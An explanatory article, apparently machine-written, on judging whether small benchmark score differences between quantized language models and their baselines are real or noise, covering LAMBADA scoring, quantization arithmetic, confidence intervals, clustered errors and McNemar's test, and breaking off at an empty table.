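# Telling a real quantization effect from noise in small zero-shot benchmark comparisons

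## What LAMBADA and other zero-shot benchmarks measure, and what quantization changes

Quantization means storing a language model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. A quantized model takes less memory and often runs faster, but it is no longer exactly the same model. Its makers therefore usually run both it and the original (the baseline) on a few standard tests, called benchmarks, and report both scores. The differences are often tiny, and some favor the baseline while others favor the quantized model.

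In *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), two very large models scored higher on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model supplies the last word of a short passage, after being quantized to 4 bits. A newer model gained 0.05 in *Theory-optimal Quantization Based on Flatness* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), while a smaller one lost 1.34 after plain rounding in *Interactions Across Blocks in Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2024). *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an 8-bit model that beat its baseline on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out which noun fills a gap, but did worse than the baseline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

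| Model and benchmark | Baseline | Quantized | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, LAMBADA | 75.59 | 76.80 | +1.21 | Frantar and colleagues |
| BLOOM-176B, LAMBADA | 67.40 | 67.71 | +0.31 | Frantar and colleagues |
| LLaMA3-70B, LAMBADA | 79.37 | 79.42 | +0.05 | Huang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B, LAMBADA | 73.92 | 72.58 | −1.34 | *Interactions Across Blocks in Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* |
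| Llama-3.1-8B, Winogrande | 76.16 | 77.43 | +1.27 | Lee and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 76.65 | 74.75 | −1.90 | Lee and colleagues |

The scores are percentages of items (questions or passages) answered correctly, and a "point" is one percentage point. The usual LAMBADA test set has 5,153 items, so half a point is 26 passages and the gain of 0.05 points is about three. None of these scores comes with a margin of error. Rounding discards information and has no obvious way of improving a model, so the gains look like luck. If luck can produce a gain of half a point, it can also produce a loss of that size.

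### How a zero-shot benchmark produces a score

In a zero-shot test, the model is given only the test item. In a few-shot test, it is also given some solved examples before the item, as Lee and colleagues did for both of their rows above.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Benchmarks use these probabilities in two main ways.

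One is to rank answer options. Many benchmarks are multiple choice: MMLU asks exam questions with four options, and HellaSwag offers several endings for a short description. The evaluation software does not have to ask the model to write anything. It appends each option to the question in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

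Here x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the option. If one option's two tokens have log-probabilities of −1.2 and −0.5, its total is −1.7. If another option's tokens have −0.9 and −1.1, its total is −2.0, so the first option counts as the model's answer because its total is higher. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) set out this procedure in full in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They develop the LM Evaluation Harness, which produces a large share of published zero-shot scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), scoring by log-likelihood is more common for models fresh from pretraining, which are not yet adapted to a question-and-answer format, while checking a written answer is standard for models with further training. The older method, log-likelihood scoring, is still in use. *How to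 Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) applies it, with the same harness, to models at successive stages of their training.

LAMBADA uses the other method, which is to check a predicted word. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) includes a passage in which a man with a cigarette steps back with his hands up. Julia reassures him that she has already focused on her friend and he only has to click the shutter. In the last sentence, he nods, gets rid of the cigarette and takes the "camera", which is the word the model has to predict.

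The software gives the model everything up to that gap and looks up which token has the highest probability. If it is "camera", the item is right. If it is "picture" or "phone", the item is wrong, however sensible the sentence would have been. When the missing word consists of several tokens, each of them has to come out on top in its turn. There is no partial credit, and a model that gives "camera" a probability of 0.9 earns the same mark as one that gives it 0.3 with every other token lower. (Published LAMBADA scores also differ somewhat in the text and matching rule behind them.)

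### How people built LAMBADA

Without the talk of focus and shutters, many different words could follow "takes the". Paperno and colleagues selected passages with this property. They started from 5,325 unpublished novels, set half aside as training text and drew passages from the other half. They then ran four simple language models on the passages and discarded as too easy any passage whose last word got a probability of at least 0.00175 from any of the four.

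Human readers then filtered the passages. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word. If the guess was right, a second person tried. If that was right too, up to ten others saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each, and the passage was kept only if all of them failed. About one in 25 passages passed, leaving 4,869 in the development set and 5,153 in the test set, or 10,022 in total. The average passage is about 75 tokens long, with between four and five sentences of context before the final one.

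In more than 80% of the passages that passed the filter, the missing word appears earlier in the text, and 48% of the missing words are names. Much of the task is therefore picking the right person or thing from those already mentioned. No model that Paperno and colleagues tried in 2016 scored above 1%. Large models now score 75% or more, and LAMBADA has become a routine check on quantized models. *FPTQ* (2023), which introduces a quantization method, uses it first as a fast test of precision but acknowledges that it may not reflect a model's overall abilities.

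### What quantization does to the numbers

Take five weights, the fixed numbers that a model learned in training: −0.70, −0.12, 0.03, 0.33 and 0.80. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. Spread evenly from the smallest weight to the largest, these make 15 steps of 0.10. The rule, in the notation of Huang and colleagues, is

Q(w) = round(w / Δ) + z

where Δ is the step (0.10) and z is a whole number that shifts the results so that they start at zero (here 7). The five weights become the integers 0, 6, 7, 10 and 15. When the model needs them, it turns them back into −0.70, −0.10, 0.00, 0.30 and 0.80. Three of the five have moved, none by more than half a step.

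A model multiplies its weights by incoming numbers and adds up the products. With inputs of 1, 1, 2, −1 and 1, the original weights give −0.29 and the rounded ones give −0.30, because the errors in the individual products (0.02, −0.06 and 0.03) mostly cancel. Coarse rounding does so little harm because errors cancel this way throughout a network with billions of weights. Using 8 bits gives 255 steps instead of 15, so the steps are finer and the errors smaller. Outliers are the main difficulty. If the last weight were 8.30 instead of 0.80, the step size would have to be 0.60, and −0.12 and 0.03 would both round to −0.10. A common remedy is to give each small group of weights its own step size.

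Quantization can round a model's weights, its activations, and its key-value cache. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each input. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, W8A8 means 8 bits for both, and W4A4KV4 means 4 bits for weights, activations, and cache. Rounding the weights usually saves the most memory. Lee and colleagues list a 70-billion-parameter model at 140 gigabytes with 16-bit weights and 35 gigabytes with 4-bit weights.

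A few names recur in the tables. Some are methods for choosing the rounding and others are number formats:

- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights column by column and adjusts the columns still to come so that they offset the error so far.
- AWQ rescales the weights that meet the largest activations, which protects them from the worst of the rounding.
- NF4 is a 4-bit format whose 16 levels lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.
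- LLM.int8() uses 8 bits for weights and activations but keeps the few dimensions with extreme values at higher precision.
- FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, with finer steps for small numbers than for large ones.

The simplest method, round-to-nearest (RTN), works as in the five-weight example and needs no data. GPTQ and AWQ need sample text to estimate the inputs each layer typically receives. This text is called the calibration sample, a term unrelated to "calibrated" confidence. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens each from a web crawl, and Huang and colleagues still give 128 as a typical number. A different sample would have produced a slightly different quantized model.

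### Why most answers stay the same

Rounding errors pass through the model's layers and slightly shift the scores of the candidate answers. Whether the model's answer changes depends on how close the top scores were before the shift.

Suppose the baseline gives "camera" a probability of 0.80 and the next most likely word 0.04. The gap between their scores (log-probabilities), called the margin, is 3.0. In another LAMBADA passage, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery discuss a craftsman, and the model has to name the last speaker. Suppose it gives Gabriel (the right answer) 0.36 and Heather 0.34, a margin of 0.06. If rounding lowers the top word's score by 0.05 and raises the second word's by 0.05 in both passages, "camera" stays far ahead, but Heather replaces Gabriel as the top answer. (The passages are real, but the probabilities are invented.) *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving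 Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that the top answer cannot change if every option's score moves by less than half the margin.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) checked this on benchmarks in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measuring the margin as a plain difference in probability. When they quantized Llama-2-70B to 4 bits and ran MMLU, answers changed mostly where the baseline's margin had been small. The baseline's wrong answers had a smaller average margin than its right ones (0.43 against 0.76) and changed more often (13.2% against 5.0%). This largely explains the odd gains in the table above. Wrong answers are more likely to be close calls, so rounding changes them more often, and some of them become right.

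If the shifts behave like random noise, the chance of a change follows from the margin. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) works this out for reward models, which score the answers of other models. With m for the margin and σ for the typical size of the shift in it,

P(change) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An exact tie gives 50%, a margin of one σ gives 16%, and a margin of two gives about 2%. Over 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the changed decisions had margins below two σ. Near the tie itself, *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) finds something very like a coin toss. In two models that generate text by filling in many positions at once, 47% and 51% of token choices with a margin below 0.1 changed under 4-bit rounding.

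Noise does not explain all the changes. The same formula failed for some language models acting as judges of other models' answers. For a 3-billion-parameter judge with plain 4-bit rounding, it predicted changes in 23.6% of decisions, but 37.6% changed, including many with margins that should have been safe. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tracked the margins of a 421-million-parameter model that picks among options and writes no text, rounding its weights to fewer and fewer bits. At 8 bits the margins hardly moved and 0.5% of decisions changed. At 4 bits 5.4% changed, and at 3 bits 15.3% did. At 3 bits the margins had fallen by 1.23 on average as well as scattering. A systematic fall like that is real damage, which a benchmark comparison should detect.

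The number of items a model decides by a small margin depends on the test as well as on the model. In Khan and Tiwari's experiments, the margin was below one for 4% of items of the kind the model had trained on and 59% of questions from public benchmarks. The same rounding changed several times as many decisions on the public questions. When rounding changes a close decision, the model usually switches to the answer it had ranked second. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks with software tools, found that only 0.18% of the failures after quantization were of a new kind.

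### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

A quantized model's score can therefore change because rounding systematically harmed the model, or because a few nearly tied answers happened to change in the same direction. Statistics has three standard terms for distinguishing these causes, which a coin-toss example can explain.

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the most likely result is 50 heads, but 47 or 54 would not be surprising. The standard error is the typical size of this chance deviation. For 100 tosses it is 5 percentage points, so about seven in ten series of 100 tosses land between 45 and 55 heads. For 10,000 tosses it is half a point. A benchmark works in much the same way, with each item corresponding to a toss and each right answer to a head. Its items are a sample of the items its makers could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different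 score.

Now suppose a coin that may be biased gives 56 heads in 100 tosses. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, here about 46% to 66%. The 95% means that if we repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Since 50% lies inside the interval, the coin may well be fair, but it may also favour heads quite strongly.

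The p-value is the probability that a fair coin tossed 100 times would give a number of heads at least as far from 50 as 56 is, in either direction. That happens about 27% of the time, so p = 0.27. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and this result is far above that threshold. With 5,600 heads in 10,000 tosses, p would be practically zero.

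A p-value of 0.27 does not mean that the coin has a 27% chance of being fair, and a high p-value does not show that there is no effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, a quantized 7-billion-parameter model tested on 198 exam questions from one MMLU subject. Thirty-four answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, so the score stayed the same. The test compares only the number of losses with the number of gains, so it correctly returned p = 1.0 even though about a third of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

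## Sampling error when a benchmark has few items

The share of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin has a standard error of 5 points. An accuracy score on a 100-item benchmark has a similar standard error, whose size depends only on the model's true accuracy p and the number of items n.

Give the model a mark of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and let p be the share it would get right among all items of that kind. The average mark is then p. A right answer lies 1 − p above this average and happens with probability p. A wrong one lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

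p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the items are independent, their variances add up, so the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so the observed accuracy takes its place. Under a normal (bell-shaped) curve, 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard errors of the center, which gives the usual 95% interval. For a model that scores 74% on LAMBADA, about what LLaMA-2-7B gets at 16 bits, the numbers are:

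| Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.39 | ±8.6 | 65.4% to 82.6% |
| 500 | 1.96 | ±3.8 | 70.2% to 77.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.39 | ±2.7 | 71.3% to 76.7% |
| 5,153 (full test set) | 0.61 | ±1.2 | 72.8% to 75.2% |

Halving the error takes four times as many items. The accuracy matters less, except near the ends of the scale: with 100 items, the standard error is 5.0 points at an accuracy of 50% and 2.2 points at 95%. (All of this concerns a single score. The difference between two models on the same items has its own standard error, usually a smaller one.)

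*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of items and the standard error with every score, for example 74.0% (0.6%). Few papers do this; *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### How much real scores scatter

According to the formula, if you split a benchmark at random into sets of 100 items, a model's scores on those sets should scatter by four or five points. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) tested this in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*. They used four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, each at 16 bits and in the 4-bit format NF4, and tested them on MMLU, HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They drew five non-overlapping splits of 100 items from each benchmark, which gave five scores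 for each of the 32 combinations of model, precision and benchmark.

In 25 of the 32 cases, the standard deviation of the five scores was within 1.5 points of the formula's value. The table below shows the three largest differences and two more typical results.

| Model, precision and benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Observed spread (points) | Predicted spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, 4-bit, MMLU | 23.8 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
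| Pythia-2.8B, 4-bit, ARC-Easy | 26.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 16-bit, Winogrande | 56.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, 16-bit, MMLU | 45.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit, Winogrande | 71.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

This is a fairly weak test because a standard deviation computed from only five numbers is very uncertain. Zhuang and colleagues calculate that chance alone can put it anywhere from 35% to 167% of the true value. All but one of the 32 results fall within that range, and the exception (OPT-2.7B on MMLU, at 170%) is just outside it. The data therefore fit the formula, but they would also fit a somewhat larger or smaller spread. The 32 results are also not independent, because all the models answered the same items.

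Chance is probably enough to explain the OPT exception. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that it comes from MMLU's 57 subjects, since each split contains a different mix of them, but when single questions are drawn at random from the whole pool, p(1 − p) already includes the variation between easy and hard subjects. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) gives evidence for this from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from only 12 code repositories. With 40 tasks drawn at random, the ordinary 95% interval contained the full 500-task score 95% of the time.

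The scatter is large compared with the effect of quantization. Over all 500 items, the 4-bit and 16-bit scores differed by 3.2 points in one of the 16 pairs and by at most 1.4 points in the other 15. Someone who tested the 16-bit model on one split and the 4-bit model on another would mostly have measured chance differences between the splits.

### Very small samples and very high scores

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a normal curve more closely as their number grows. The approximation can be poor with few items or with a score near 0 or 100%. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. For 98 out of 100, the interval runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, past the highest possible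 score. This happens at scores between about 96% and 100% with 100 items, and between about 84% and 100% with 20 items.

Both faults arise because the formula uses the observed accuracy in place of the true one. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It asks which true accuracies p would put the observed score p̂ within 1.96 of *their own* standard errors. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two limits:

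[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 74 right answers out of 100, the Wilson interval is 64.6% to 81.6%. It is about as wide as the simple interval, 65.4% to 82.6%, but roughly a point lower. The two methods differ more near 100%, where the Wilson interval is 93.0% to 99.4% for 98 out of 100 and 83.9% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should stop using the simple interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 100%, simulated test results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often with fewer items. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to see how the average varies, also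 did worse with fewer items. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95%, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely.

Arawjo repeated the exercise for evalstats, a software package for small evaluations, with true accuracies from 2% to 98% and with small samples of real benchmark results. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy.

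| Items | Simple, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Simple, real results | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

In its worst simulated case, the simple interval contained the true value only 16.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the Wilson interval in its worst case. The simple interval fails mostly when the true accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 2% gets all 15 items wrong about 74% of the time, and the simple interval then has zero width and excludes the true value.

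On this evidence, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores and advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

For a LAMBADA score of 74%, the choice between the simple interval and Wilson's hardly matters. With 100 items and a true accuracy of 74%, the simple interval contains the truth about 94% of the time. The bigger problem is that both intervals are 17 points wide. The critique of the simple interval matters more for small tests on which a model scores close to 100%, and for the separate subjects of a large benchmark such as MMLU, each of which is a small test. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple interval works with thousands of items, but don't say at what number of items it starts to fail. They argue, rightly it seems, that the better intervals are just as easy to compute and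 no worse for large n, so nobody has to decide whether n is large enough.

### Items that are not independent

Neither interval helps if the sample is unrepresentative. To save time, evaluators sometimes run only the first 1,000 items of a benchmark, which are a random sample only if someone has shuffled the file. If the file lists MMLU's questions subject by subject, the first 1,000 cover only a handful of the 57 subjects, and the score may be off by several points that the standard error doesn't account for. A random sample of the same size takes no longer to run. Zhuang and colleagues drew their splits with a fixed random seed and released the item numbers so that others can use the same items.

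A harder problem is that many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP and RACE-H, two tests of reading comprehension, ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each of its 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong together, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of items in the same group:

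SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks (0 or 1) on two different items in the same group, s̄ is the overall accuracy, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each in both orders. The product is positive when the model gets both items right or both wrong. If marks within a group are unrelated, the products cancel and the formula reduces to the ordinary standard error. If they always agree, each group counts as a single item.

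Miller computed both versions for models from Anthropic. The last column of the table gives the number of unrelated items that would provide the same precision, calculated from the ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Equivalent unrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 710 |
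| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

Clustered errors need many groups. Qiu demonstrated this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics question from a template. A small mathematics model's score varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates, with ten variants of each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the right value only 51% of the time. Redrawing whole templates, the bootstrap version of clustering, raised this to 85%. For 40 programming tasks from two repositories, redrawing whole repositories reached 53%. For tasks from one repository it never worked, since a single group contains no information about how groups differ.

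Qiu's solution is to take that information from earlier results. If ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups, and each group has m items, the standard error grows by a factor of

√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

Variants of the same template had a correlation of ρ = 0.74, so with ten variants per template, the standard error is 2.77 times the ordinary one. It rises from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured.

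LAMBADA's items are also grouped, since its 10,022 development and test passages come from about 2,660 novels, or nearly four per novel. The interval for the full test set would widen from ±1.2 to about ±1.3 points if passages from one novel were as loosely related as tasks from one code repository in Qiu's data (ρ = 0.037), and to about ±2.1 if they were as alike as variants of one template. The ±1.3 figure is more plausible because passages from the same novel usually test different words in different scenes, but ±1.2 is still best read as a minimum.

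### Whether a fixed benchmark has sampling error

An obvious objection is that a LAMBADA score involves no sampling. Everyone who runs the benchmark uses the same 5,153 passages, and checking the most probable word requires no random draw. Running the same model again therefore gives the same score, apart from small effects of hardware and software.

The sampling error in a benchmark score depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, explains that the work distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar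 questions. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

The objection is correct for a claim about those exact 5,153 passages, where the sampling error is zero. If someone instead runs a random 1,000 passages to estimate the score on all 5,153, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of passages run and N is the size of the full set. This narrows the interval from ±2.7 points to ±2.4.

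But people who publish a quantized model usually mean that it will still work on the text its users give it. For that claim, LAMBADA's 5,153 passages from unpublished novels are a sample, and the full ±1.2 points apply. Even this interval applies only to passages that could have passed LAMBADA's filters. The standard error doesn't measure how far success on them carries over to contracts or computer code.

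## Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a 16-bit model gets 74.0% of LAMBADA's 5,153 passages right and its 4-bit version gets 75.2%. If exactly one of the two models is right on about 7% of the passages, which is typical for 4-bit models on LAMBADA, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand times. Many readers would still put the gain down to chance because the models' 95% intervals overlap (72.8% to 75.2% and 74.0% to 76.4%).

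### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Checking whether the two 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test, even when the models answered different items. If each score has a standard error of s, the difference between them has a standard error of √(s² + s²), or about 1.41s, so it becomes significant at 1.96 × 1.41s, or about 2.77s. The intervals don't separate until the scores are 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s, apart. Any difference between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

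This mistake is well known in other fields. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, which covers household health surveys, explains that the p-value is below 0.05 when two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, but is not necessarily above 0.05 when they do. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the overlap rule among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

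Even after this correction, the LAMBADA difference of 1.2 points falls short of the threshold, which is 1.7 points when s is about 0.61. The larger mistake is to treat the two scores as independent when both models answered the same passages.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, the 10-point gap is stronger evidence of a real difference. Similarly, a benchmark that happens to contain many easy passages raises the scores of both the baseline and the quantized model, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of this luck.

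Miller gives the formula for the standard error of the difference:

SE(difference) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the models' marks on the same items. When r is 0, the formula reduces to the one for independent scores. In the LAMBADA example, r is 0.82, and the standard error of the difference falls from 0.86 points to 0.36.

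The correlation is usually lower between models that are not versions of each other. Wang measured more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of a single score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing typically lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8 for a model that solves half of them. A quantized model resembles its baseline much more closely than most pairs of models resemble each other, so pairing reduces the standard error more.

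The formula for independent scores is still correct if the models answered different items, for example because two companies each ran their own random subset of a benchmark.

### The two-by-two table

Four counts contain all the necessary information, so there is no need to calculate the correlation. The table below sorts the items of a hypothetical test on 1,000 LAMBADA passages by which of the two models got them right. The letters come from *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026).

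| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | d = 712 | b = 28 |
| **Baseline wrong** | c = 40 | a = 220 |

The baseline's accuracy is (b + d)/N, here 74.0%, and the quantized model's is (c + d)/N, or 75.2%. When you subtract the second from the first, d drops out:

net difference = (b − c)/N

A positive result is a loss from quantization and a negative one is a gain, so the result here, −12/1,000, is a gain of 1.2 points. The items counted in b and c are called flips, and the flip rate, (b + c)/N, is 6.8% here.

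To find the standard error, give each item a value of +1 if only the baseline got it right, −1 if only the quantized model did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the net difference. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every flip has a square of 1 and every other item a square of 0, so the average square is simply the flip rate. If there is no true difference between the models, the true average is zero, and the variance equals the flip rate. Dividing by N and taking the square root gives

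SE = √( flip rate / N ) = √(b + c) / N

For the 1,000 passages, the standard error is √68/1,000, or 0.82 points, so the gain of 1.2 points is about 1.5 standard errors. At the same rates, the full test set would have b = 144 and c = 206. The gain would still be 1.2 points, but the standard error would be 0.36 points, so the gain would be 3.3 standard errors.

A confidence interval should not assume that the true difference is zero, so its variance is the flip rate minus the square of the net difference. Subtracting the square has little effect when the difference is small (here the variance falls from 0.0680 to 0.0679). The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.8 points with 1,000 passages, and from a gain of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.9 points with the full set.

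### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for such tables in 1947. If quantization has made the model neither better nor worse, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test calculates how often b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b and c did. Items that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't affect the result.

Write n for the number of flips, b + c. The probability that exactly k of them are losses is

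P(k) = n! / ( k! (n − k)! ) × (1/2)ⁿ

The one-sided p-value for a loss is the sum of P(k) for all k from b up to n. The two-sided p-value is twice the smaller tail, which means twice the sum of P(k) from 0 up to whichever of b and c is smaller. (If b and c are equal, it is 1.)

With few flips, you can calculate the p-value by hand. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tests quantized models on 67 tasks in Polish that require software tools. The 4-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter model solved 34 of them and the 8-bit version solved 30, a difference of 6 percentage points. Of the 12 flips, 8 favored the 4-bit version and 4 favored the 8-bit version. Twelve coins can fall in 4,096 ways, and 794 of these have four heads or fewer. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2 × 794/4,096 = 0.39, so the 4-bit version's lead is well within chance. Between the 2-bit and 8-bit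 versions, 21 flips favored the 8-bit version and one favored the 2-bit version, for a p-value of about 0.00001.

The two-sided test cannot reach p = 0.05 with fewer than six flips, however many items the benchmark has. With five flips, the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, even if all five go the same way.

For the hypothetical LAMBADA test, the two-sided p-value is about 0.18 with 28 losses and 40 gains on 1,000 passages. With 144 losses and 206 gains on all 5,153, it is about 0.001.

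### One-sided or two-sided

Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided test for a loss because they want to know whether a more efficient version of a model has become worse. When the observed result is a loss, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, so the test detects real losses more often. This is legitimate if the tester chose the direction before seeing the result and would treat any gain, however large, as "no loss found".

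A one-sided test for a loss can't support a claimed gain, which needs a two-sided test. On the 1,000 passages, the test for a loss gives p = 0.94, which means only that the data show no sign of a loss. The one-sided test for a gain gives p = 0.09, but hardly anyone predicts a gain from rounding in advance. People test for one because they have seen one, and would have tested for a loss if the score had gone down. If they choose the direction after seeing the result and use a threshold of 0.05, they will find a "significant" effect in up to 10% of cases where there is none.

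### Variants of the test

The exact test is cautious. With a small number of flips only a few p-values are possible, and the chance of getting one below 0.05 is usually well under 5%. The mid-p version reduces this problem by subtracting the probability of the exact split observed:

mid-p = two-sided p − P(b)

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates the false alarm rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs of observations and no true difference. With a threshold of 5%, the false alarm rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test and 3.5% for the mid-p test. The mid-p test's rate is not guaranteed to stay below 5%, but it did in every scenario. The usual normal approximation, which divides b − c by √(b + c), had a rate above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%.

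Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever reporting the exact one. The choice matters most for small benchmarks and hardly at all for those with hundreds of flips. For the 67 Polish tasks, the mid-p value is 0.27 and the exact value is 0.39. In the LAMBADA example, they are 0.15 and 0.18 on 1,000 passages, and with 350 flips they differ by less than 0.0002. The exact test has the advantage that it can't exceed its stated false alarm rate.

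The paired bootstrap is another option. You draw N items at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between the two models' scores on them. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the differences serve as a confidence interval. Each draw has to use the same items for both models, because drawing items separately treats the scores as independent. Wang used 500 programming tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same model. Bootstrapping each run separately showed no meaningful difference, while the paired bootstrap put the difference at 1.7 standard errors.

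For a plain difference in accuracy, the bootstrap gives nearly the same answer as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the score or the sampling is complicated. For scores that are not simply right or wrong, such as how closely a written answer matches a reference text, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. It repeatedly swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen items and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one. A 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B lost 4 points on such a score, and this test gave p = 0.00001. McNemar's test on the same scores converted to pass or fail gave weaker evidence, p = 0.04, because the conversion discards how much each score changed.

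All of these tests assume independent items. If flips on passages from the same novel tend to go the same way, the real standard error is larger than √(flip rate/N). Miller gives a clustered standard error that adds up the differences within each group before squaring them.

### The same difference with different flip rates

Dutta and colleagues published both the change in accuracy and the flip rate for LAMBADA, which is enough to work out b and c. The table gives exact two-sided test results for six of their 28 comparisons. The last two columns are calculated from their published numbers.

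| Model and method | Change (points) | Flip rate (%) | Standard error (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
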